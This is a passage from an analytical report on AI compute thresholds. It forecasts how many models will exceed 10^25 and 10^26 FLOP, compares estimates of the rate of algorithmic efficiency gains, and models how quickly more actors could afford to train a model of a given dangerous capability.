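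Epoch AI also changed one input at a time to see which ones matter. At first, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depends mainly on how many developers train near the frontier, because only frontier models are that large. By 2030 this hardly matters, since 10²⁶ FLOP will be an ordinary size. The spread of model sizes and the total number of models matter throughout. Replacing the spread of 2010 with that of 2017 can change the count by a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect, and price-performance and the length of training runs have very little effect.

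The same change can raise the count under one method and lower it under the other. Suppose one developer doubles the size of the world's largest run. In Kumar and Manning's model, total compute is fixed, so less remains for everyone else and fewer models pass the threshold. Epoch AI sets the number of models separately and scales their sizes to the largest run, so more models pass. Kumar and Manning's approach seems more realistic when chips are scarce, as they were in early 2026, and Epoch AI's when one developer's big investment is a sign that everyone is spending more.

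The two median forecasts are close for the start of 2027, at 24 and about 30 models above 10²⁶, but diverge to 47 and about 80 a year later. The early agreement is weak support for either forecast because both draw on the same Epoch AI database.

Epoch AI tested its projection by using data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019. An error of five matters because only about 20 new models passed 10²⁵ in 2024. The test extended the overall trend in training compute directly, so it didn't check the investment figures that define the scenarios.

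### How the forecasts are doing

When Epoch AI last published a full list, in mid-2025, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP was close to Kumar and Manning's projection. Their median rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 at the halfway point, and Epoch AI had found 33. But eight of the 33 have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. The count could have been as low as 25 if none of those eight belong on the list, or as high as 55 if all eight do and so do the 22 other models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out.

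Both forecasts seem too high for the 10²⁶ threshold. Kumar and Manning expected seven models to exceed it by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected about ten, but only three models from that year have published compute estimates above it: Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4.

The missing models may well exist, and four to seven undisclosed ones would be enough to close the gap. Grok 4 was still the largest run of known size in September 2026. If the fivefold annual trend had continued after it, some developer would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP within about five months. Either growth at the frontier stopped in 2025 or developers stopped publishing enough to estimate their compute, and the second explanation fits the hardware data far better. Even the smallest of the five leading US fleets at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days.

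The published estimates are also rough. Epoch AI labels each one as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and the two thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart. A better estimate could move a model across either threshold.

The model counts can't settle the matter, so it helps to check the forecasts' inputs. The supply of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold growth in Dean's forecast. But Dean's forecast reaches 3.4-fold growth only if the share of capacity used for AI also rises by half every year. If that share has stopped rising, Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold growth is much too fast. Replacing 4.1 with 2.5 in the approximate formula lowers each of their 2028 medians by about 30 models, to roughly 135 above 10²⁵ and 50 above 10²⁶.

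Epoch AI's inputs have held up better. It expected price-performance to improve by about 30% a year, less than the 49% it has since measured across all chip sales. In its median scenario, the largest run at the start of 2027 uses about $27 billion of hardware. A single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic had already cost about $35 billion by September 2026. That sum may cover more than the hardware, and Anthropic doesn't have to use the whole site for one run, but spending on this scale is clearly possible.

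On the available evidence, the forecasts for 2025 were about right at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they are two to three times the count in the published record, though undisclosed models could account for all of the difference. Kumar and Manning's median for 2028 is probably somewhat high unless growth in the chip supply speeds up again.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator who doesn't want the number of covered models to keep growing can define the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, with no upward trend from 2025 to 2028. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A narrower band, within a factor of about three, would contain 6 to 8 models a year.

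The approximate formula shows why the number is stable. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, M / R is always 10, and ln(10) divided by 16% is between 14 and 15, however much total compute grows. This stability comes from assuming that k and *s* will stay in the same ranges, and the forecast isn't independent evidence that they will. In 2021, 19 models were within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice the method's median of nine.

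EU law already leans towards a relative definition. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission may update the threshold so that it still singles out the most advanced models. Drafters of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules on systemic risk, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will soon cover more than that. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

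A moving threshold keeps the paperwork manageable, but it eventually excludes models that are dangerous because of their absolute capability. Suppose, as in the running example, that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a model of that size drops out of the top tenfold band after about 17 months. The rule then no longer covers new models of that size, though they are just as dangerous and many more actors can train them. The number of models covered would stay at 15 a year while the number of dangerous models kept rising.

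Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier. Distance from the frontier may be the better measure for some cyberattacks, but for a harm with a fixed compute requirement, such as biological misuse, an estimate of N needs the fixed threshold.

### From models to actors

Neither forecast covers all models. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI bases its projection on notable models with such estimates. It warns that at thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true number of models could be four or more times its projection. In the median scenario, 10²⁶ FLOP will be that far below the frontier by 2030, so the total could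 be more than 900 models, compared with the 235 notable models projected. Kumar and Manning's medians are too low for the same reason.

The number of models also doesn't show how many actors could train one. The count includes a company with eight models eight times and leaves out companies that could train a model but haven't. It also leaves out anyone who trains a model in secret, as an actor planning to misuse it probably would. The 33 models of mid-2025 came from 12 organisations. At that ratio, the 165 models forecast for 2028 would come from about 60 organisations, but hundreds of actors can probably afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP already.

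A rough projection of the number of actors can instead start from the chips they own. If total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the five largest owners keep increasing their share as they did in 2024 and 2025, everyone else's computing power will grow about 2.2-fold a year, or about tenfold in three years. An owner outside the top five that had 14,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grew at that average rate would have about 145,000 by the end of 2028, the number the running example requires.

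Nobody has counted owners of that size. They probably include a few dozen smaller cloud companies and perhaps twenty national projects, if Nvidia's sales to such projects are spread fairly evenly. Adding those to today's 10 to 30 actors gives between 50 and 100 by the end of 2028, even if algorithms don't improve.

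## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Training methods do keep improving, so the compute that the running example requires will fall below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it falls *g*-fold each year, the requirement after *t* years is

R(t) = R(0) / g<sup>t</sup>

Central estimates of *g* run from about 2 to 20. Researchers disagree partly because they have little data and partly because they haven't all measured the same thing.

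### Catch-up and frontier progress

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could train an equally accurate classifier with 44 times fewer operations, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

This is catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to achieve an existing capability. Frontier progress is the extra capability that leading developers gain each year from better methods, without more compute. It is much harder to measure because it requires comparison with models that nobody has trained. For example, Epoch AI notes in its 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress* that there is no record of how capable GPT-4 would have been if OpenAI had used ten times as much compute with the methods of the time.

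Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier. Suppose the best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A follower that trains on its output might match it with far less compute, but this method doesn't give anyone a better model for 10²⁵ FLOP. The first developer to reach a capability may also have used more compute than it needed, in which case followers can use much less without any new ideas.

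Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency mattered far more below the frontier than at it. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the training compute of the best model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold, which was enough to explain all of the improvement in test scores. Below the frontier, the least compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Over the 30 months of data, those falls work out to at least 5-fold and 36-fold a year.

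Counting the actors above a fixed threshold requires the catch-up rate. The frontier rate matters for predicting when a capability will first appear.

### Estimates from existing models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of the threefold annual figure in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It covers hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fits them to a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

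L = E + A / (q<sub>N</sub>N)<sup>α</sup> + B / (q<sub>D</sub>D)<sup>β</sup>

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that would remain however large the model became. The factors q<sub>N</sub> and q<sub>D</sub> describe how well developers use parameters and data, and the fit assumes that both grow exponentially with time. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a reduction of 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold over the whole period. A 95% interval for the yearly reduction, recalculated with newer data, is 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, not fine-tuning or the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering.

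Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. One test is useful for only a year or two, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, by 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability, C. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

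The slope k shows how much capability extra compute adds, and b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of the same generation share methods and data. They got an average k of 0.168, with b rising by 0.297 a year, so

g = e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The three generations of Llama, taken separately, give rates of 4, 5 and 20, with error margins ranging from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20 but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They did exclude models they knew were trained on a larger model's output, so the sixfold figure doesn't account for that kind of training, which is one of a follower's main advantages.

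They also found that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, more than half of the 0.55 units that leading models gain. This conflicts with Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains all of the gain at the frontier, partly because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which set all the recent records in the other dataset. Their figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is also a very uncertain outside estimate, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

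A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Scher did this in 2025 for models released since 2023. His median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed each year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold. His forecast is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues tried a similar method as a check and got about tenfold, with results from 2 to 400.

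These lines often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. At one capability level, Scher's rate was 30,000-fold a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. xAI probably used more compute than it needed. If the difference were instead due to a month of algorithmic progress, the same pace would cut the compute required 240-million-fold in a year. The running example takes its threshold from Grok 4, so if Grok 4's capabilities were dangerous, the compute needed to reach them would have been around 10²⁶ FLOP within about a month of its release.

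The price of using models provides a partial check. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated how much it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose providers compete on price, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

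That threefold saving is in inference compute, so it can't be used directly as *g*. *The Price of Progress* cites a rule of thumb that a model's inference compute rises with the square root of its training compute, which would make a threefold saving in inference compute equivalent to a ninefold saving in training compute. But the rule assumes a fixed balance between model size and training data, and developers often train small models on extra data so that they need less compute to run, so the saving in training compute is probably less than ninefold.

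Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold figure for shared progress also needs converting to an annual rate. It compares models from October 2022 to September 2023 with models from July 2024 to March 2025. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The gain wasn't steady, though. In their regression, all of it came before the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, although the margins of error allow for a modest later gain. The rate also depends on the capability, since shared progress on a mathematics test was 11-fold.

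Epoch AI has reviewed most of this literature, and its best guess is that the total training compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The review's author, who worked on several of the estimates, says this guess could change from day to day. The guess is higher than most pre-training figures because it includes post-training, for which there is hardly any public data. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at threefold a year, without explanation. Multiplying that by threefold progress in pre-training would give ninefold a year.

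| Estimate | Method | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Formula for prediction error | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, adjusted for developer | Non-reasoning models, 2022–2025 | 3.5-fold (converted) | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Many tests combined into one scale | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1–50 |
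| Scher | Least compute at each capability level | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold; forecast of 20-fold | 2–200 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given test score | Inference, 2024–2025 | 3-fold | Not given |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on published estimates | All training | 10-fold | 2–50 |

### Objections to the estimates

Developers may tune their models to do well on popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Newer models would then look more efficient than they are. Epoch AI accepts this but lowers its estimate only slightly, because the improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent. The concern is greater for catastrophic misuse, because commercial developers have strong reasons to improve their models at mathematics and programming and much less reason to improve them at making pathogens. The compute needed for a dangerous capability could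 therefore fall more slowly than the compute needed for a good test score.

Reasoning models raise a different problem because they do better partly by generating much more text before answering, which lowers the training compute they need but increases the inference cost of each use. By one estimate in Epoch AI's review, early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. *The Price of Progress* counts the extra text and still finds falling prices. An attacker who needs only a few hundred good answers can also afford to pay more for each, so the extra inference cost hardly matters for that kind of misuse.

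The shift to reasoning models may also have been a one-time gain. Scher's data start in 2023 and include that shift, so the rate they give will be too high for later years unless developers find a comparable improvement.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes the most damaging objection to the statistical estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. A simplified version of its formula, with only the training data, is

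ln L = ln B − β ln D − β<sub>year</sub> (Y − Y₀)

where Y is the year. The coefficient β measures how much more data reduces the error, and β<sub>year</sub> measures how much the error falls each year with the same data. The rate of progress is β<sub>year</sub> / β, just as Ho and colleagues' rate depends on dividing the yearly gain by k.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do better for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole improvement to data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The bias can also go the other way, because a company whose methods are good enough to beat its rivals with a modest amount of data has less reason to collect more. The estimated rate is then too high. In Whitfill's simulation, where true progress was 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between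 data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these biases too seriously.

Whitfill has some evidence that the threefold figure is too high. Experiments that keep the methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while the fit in *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so if β is nine times too small, the logarithm of *g* is nine times too high. If this correction held for the whole estimate, a threefold annual improvement would become one of about 13%. But Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the low β to the size of the models in its data.

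Later work deals with part of the problem. Ho and colleagues measure k separately within each generation of Llama, so differences between developers can't distort it, but this leaves only 12 models, all from one company. Mertens and colleagues estimate a separate effect for each major developer. Both still find progress of several-fold a year, and Whitfill's own 2025 estimate, with Snodin and Becker, is threefold. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but many of these studies use the same Epoch AI data.

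### Gains that grow with scale

Whitfill suggests using experiments to avoid the bias, because an experimenter can change the method and keep everything else the same. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 came from.

They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components, such as its optimiser and its way of encoding word order, with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual savings over an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold because the savings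 overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with the older components improved at almost the same rate as each other when scaled up.

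At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a projected 352-fold gain. Another 3.7-fold comes from a 2022 finding that model size and training text should grow together, which corrected a 2020 rule that favoured large models with relatively little text. This correction also matters more at larger scales. The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two innovations make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

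For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency might have improved only about 20-fold since 2012, or 1.3-fold a year. That is less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. These experiments support Sanderson and colleagues' suggestion that the switch to Transformers would help large runs most. An actor who can afford only small runs has therefore benefited much less from new architectures than a large company has.

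The weak point is the extrapolation. None of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷. The first version of the paper extended the trends to 10²³ FLOP, at which Epoch AI puts the total gain at over 20,000-fold. The revised calculation stops at 1.3 × 10²², but that is still five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, and the running example is another 38,000 times larger. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain, which supports their ranking of the causes more than their estimate of the total gain.

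Their work also changes how to interpret a past rate. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM, although nobody had improved the method since the switch. The same models would show no progress when compared with the first Transformer. An actor who starts today already uses a Transformer, so they can't gain from the switch. The compute required for the running example will therefore fall only if developers find further improvements, and a historical rate measured against LSTMs doesn't show how quickly they will.

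### Better data

A tenfold annual rate is hard to explain by changes in architecture alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds it implausible that new algorithms produced such a gain, because the two models work in broadly similar ways.

Beren Millidge thinks most of the progress comes from better training data, an argument Epoch AI's review discusses. Early developers trained on raw web pages, while later ones filter the text, choose the mixture of sources carefully, pay experts to write examples and use strong models to generate more. Surge AI, which supplies such data, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

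Training on data from a stronger model can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, and most efficiency estimates likewise leave out the stronger model's compute. Only actors who can use a stronger model's output can count on this saving.

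*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) goes further and estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author says they have no experience training language models, but checks the estimate against a real case. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In nanochat, a recent project by Andrej Karpathy, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Cheaper hardware explains roughly a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 100, over seven years, is about 1.9-fold a year. The author guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, the largest single share.

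This is only one comparison, with a model that is tiny by current standards. The result fits both explanations, because architectural improvements help small training runs less and nanochat trains on carefully selected educational text.

Neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Some of the studies that found rapid progress tried to exclude models trained on other models' output. Gundlach and colleagues also report that most of the older web datasets in one large comparison differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than innovations that need scale. Better data would also explain why Mertens and colleagues found such large gains among small models, even though the architecture experiments suggest that small models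 should have gained least.

### Which rate for which actor

Who benefits from algorithmic progress depends on what causes it. Innovations that need scale mainly help actors with large budgets. Public datasets help everybody, while expert-written data helps those who can pay for it or steal it. No study has measured a separate rate for each type of actor, so the table below is a judgement based on these findings.

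| Actor | Yearly fall in compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A company or state with experienced staff and access to stronger models' output | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Epoch AI's guess for all training |
| An actor that relies on published methods and public data | 3-fold (2 to 6) | Pre-training estimates and shared progress |
| A group that can afford only small runs and has no stronger model to learn from | 1.3-fold to 2-fold | Small-scale experiments and nanochat |

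An actor can move up the table by gaining access to a stronger model. The tenfold rate may be too high for a state that has to work in secret, if secrecy prevents it from hiring experienced people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that all the rates could rise if AI systems take over much of the research into better algorithms, which is the kind of intellectual work that developers may automate early.

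Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, but he included more efficient ways of running models on their chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how this can lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The engineers could claim a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an estimator who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation would count that gain twice by including it.

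All these rates come from language models, so they may not apply to specialised biological tools. High rates are also safer to apply over a few years than over a decade, because over longer periods they imply implausible gains, such as a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Even for one type of actor, using a single rate would greatly overstate how certain the evidence is. Over three years, the compute required falls 8-fold at an annual rate of 2, 27-fold at 3, 1,000-fold at 10 and 125,000-fold at 50. At the slowest of these rates, the running example would then require about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 18,000 H100s could complete in 100 days. At the fastest, it would require 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one H100 could complete in about four months.

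## Testing how the count changes with the rate

How soon an actor with less than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train the running example depends on how much compute they have and how fast the requirement falls. The waits and counts below are calculated from assumed inputs. They show how sensitive the estimate is to those inputs and aren't forecasts.

### The wait for one actor

The delay formula given earlier also works with compute in place of money. If the running example needs C FLOP at the start, the requirement falls *g*-fold a year and an actor can afford B FLOP, the wait in years is

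t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

An actor with 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, has a fiftieth of the compute it needs. If *g* is 3, it waits ln 50 / ln 3, or about 3.6 years.

The table uses values of 3, 10 and 60 for *g*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives 3 to 60 as the range of published estimates, and 10 is Epoch AI's best guess. The costs assume $2.95 per H100-hour.

| Compute the actor can afford (FLOP) | Cost | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 10 | Wait at g = 60 |
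|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $20 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 10²⁴ | $2 million | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10²² | $20,000 | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

The actor in the last row has a thousandth as much money as the actor in the first row but waits less than three times as long. Raising *g* from 3 to 60 shortens every wait by a factor of about 3.7.

Epoch AI raises the possibility that, shortly after frontier models become good enough to help novices make bioweapons, novices could afford to train such models themselves. A determined individual could probably find $20,000, but would have to wait between two and a half and ten years for the training cost to fall that far. "Shortly" is therefore accurate only near the fastest rate.

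The wait begins when the capability first appears. If Grok 4, the model in the running example, already had the dangerous capability at its release in July 2025, about fifteen months of each wait had passed by October 2026. At sixtyfold progress, an actor with 10²⁵ FLOP would have had enough compute in mid-2026. At threefold progress, it would still have more than two years to wait.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

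So far B has stayed constant. If hardware price-performance improves *h*-fold a year and the actor's spending grows *s*-fold, its compute after *t* years is B(hs)<sup>t</sup>, and the wait becomes

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g × h × s)

If price-performance doubles about every two years, as in Pilz and colleagues' data, *h* is about 1.4. With constant spending, the waits are then:

| Compute the actor can afford at the start (FLOP) | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 10 | Wait at g = 60 |
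|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10²⁴ | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 10²² | 7.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

Cheaper chips shorten the wait by 23% at the slowest rate and by only 8% at the fastest. Using the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 would change little, reducing the wait in the first row from 2.7 years to 2.6.

GPT-3 allows a rough check on *g* and *h* together. Pilz and colleagues note that two years after OpenAI trained it, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. That would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, so *g* would be only 2.3 if *h* was 1.4. This is one company's claim about one model, but it suggests that the slowest rate in the tables isn't unreasonably slow.

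Growth in spending can matter more than cheaper chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That figure already includes hardware progress, so it replaces *h* × *s* in the formula. A company that starts with 10²⁵ FLOP and increases its compute at that pace would wait 1.4 years at threefold progress instead of 2.7.

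Few small actors can do this. Pilz and colleagues observe that large investors have historically raised their spending much faster than others, so an *s* close to 1 seems right for most actors still waiting. A small group is more likely to get a single large sum, for instance from a rich backer. Without hardware progress, ten times as much money would shorten its wait by 2.1 years at *g* = 3, 1.0 year at *g* = 10 and about seven months at *g* = 60.

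### From waits to a count

The number of actors who qualify each year depends on how many actors have each budget. Suppose 20 actors, the middle of the earlier range of 10 to 30, can afford the compute in the running example today.

One possibility is that every tenfold band of budgets holds the same number of actors, so that there are 20 with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, another 20 in the band below, and so on. The requirement falls through log₁₀ *g* bands a year, so the count grows in a straight line:

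N(t) = 20 + 20 × t × log₁₀ g

Another possibility is that the number of actors with at least B varies as 1/B. Ten times as many actors can then afford a tenth of the compute, and the count multiplies by *g* every year:

N(t) = 20 × g<sup>t</sup>

After two years, the results are very different:

| Distribution of budgets | Count at g = 3 | Count at g = 10 | Count at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number in every tenfold band | 39 | 60 | 91 |
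| Number with at least B varies as 1/B | 180 | 2,000 | 72,000 |

With equal bands, even the fastest progress raises the count only from 20 to 91. With the 1/B distribution, the count grows 9-fold at the slowest rate and 3,600-fold at the fastest.

The best data on sizes near the top come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which covers models instead of actors. Its parameter *k*, the measure of how strongly developers concentrate compute in big models, was between 0.9 and 1.1. Going down one tenfold band divides the band's total compute by 10<sup>k</sup> and the compute of each model by 10. The number of models therefore changes by a factor of

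10 / 10<sup>k</sup> = 10<sup>1−k</sup>

At *k* = 1, all bands hold the same number of models. At *k* = 0.9, each band holds about 26% more models than the band above it, and at *k* = 1.1, each holds about 21% fewer than the band above it. Notable models therefore follow the equal-band pattern closely. The 1/B pattern would require *k* = 0, with developers spending as much compute in total on each band of small models as on the band of the largest models.

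The distribution of actors is probably steeper than this, because the database leaves out many small models and a count of models misses organisations that could afford to train one but haven't. Kumar and Manning tried lower values of *k* to allow for the missing small models. If *k* is 0.5, each band holds about three times as many models as the one above, and far below the frontier the count grows by a factor of √*g* a year, or about 3-fold when *g* is 10.

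The earlier rough counts of actors also support the 1/B pattern. If we take 20 actors at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 at 10²⁵ and 5,000 at 10²⁴ as examples, the number of actors varies roughly as 1/B<sup>0.7</sup> between the upper two thresholds and as 1/B<sup>0.9</sup> over the whole range. With an exponent of 0.8, the count after two years would be about 120, 800 or 14,000, depending on the rate, which is much closer to the 1/B pattern than to equal bands. This is only weak evidence, because the figures of 300 and 5,000 are mostly guesses about who has the money.

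A shortage of chips wouldn't rule out the steeper pattern. With the 1/B distribution, the number of qualifying actors is inversely proportional to the compute each one needs, so if they all trained the model at once, they would always need the same total, 20 × 5 × 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP. At the end of 2025, the chips not held by the five largest owners could do up to twice that in 100 days.

A shortage of skilled people would slow the growth in the count sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. With 72,000 actors, there would be roughly one conference attendee per actor. They think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but basic knowledge may not be enough to train a model like this.

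### If small actors gain less

The calculations so far assume the same *g* for every actor. Gundlach and colleagues could explain an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold for small training runs between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an actor with 10²² FLOP would wait 27 years for the running example, or 15 years if *h* is 1.4.

This wait is probably too long because of how they define the gain. They take the result the old method achieves with a given amount of compute and measure how much less compute the new method needs to match it. In the running example, that amount is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the relevant gain is the one at very large scale, whoever does the training. Someone who trains weak models on a small budget has gained little from innovations that need scale, but will get the full benefit once those innovations bring a strong model within that budget.

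Unequal access is a better reason to expect small actors to fall behind. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others. A small actor that always needed 61 times as much would wait 3.7 years longer at *g* = 3, 1.8 years longer at *g* = 10 and 1.0 year longer at *g* = 60.

A slower rate of improvement holds actors back more over time than a constant handicap does. Suppose actors with at least 10²⁵ FLOP improve tenfold a year, while poorer actors rely on published methods and improve threefold. With the 1/B distribution, the count reaches 1,000 after 1.7 years, when everyone with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has qualified. It stays there for almost two years, until the richest actors in the slower group qualify. After three years the count is still 1,000, compared with 20,000 if everyone improves tenfold a year. In reality there would be no sharp line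 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the count's growth would slow but not stop. Poorer actors who can learn from stronger models might not fall behind.

### If progress slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of research to work out what happens when compute grows more slowly. In its simplest form,

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. As A rises, each further improvement takes more experiments, so progress stays at a steady exponential rate only while E keeps growing.

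Suppose E has been growing 2.5-fold a year, like recent chip sales, and then stays constant. If progress was steady before that, a wait that would have been T years becomes

(2.5<sup>T</sup> − 1) / ln 2.5

If progress slows over time, the waits for an actor with 10²⁵ FLOP increase from 3.6, 1.7 and 1.0 years to about 27, 4.1 and 1.5 years. At an initial *g* of 10, an actor with 10²⁴ FLOP would wait about 12 years instead of 2.7 years. Long waits increase the most because progress has more time to slow down.

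A complete stop in the growth of compute is an extreme case. If E continued to grow by 50% each year, tenfold annual progress would eventually slow to about 2.8-fold. Gains that depend on scale, such as those Gundlach and colleagues measured, would also end if developers stopped building larger models.

The economic model assumes that only a lack of compute holds researchers back. If that is wrong, automating AI research with AI systems could speed up progress. Epoch AI's review gives about a 15% chance that this would lead to a 100,000-fold gain within a year. With such a gain, the individual with $20,000 would qualify in less than a year.

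### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline assumes 20 actors at the start, tenfold progress per year, the 1/B distribution, and constant budgets and chip prices, which together give 2,000 actors after two years.

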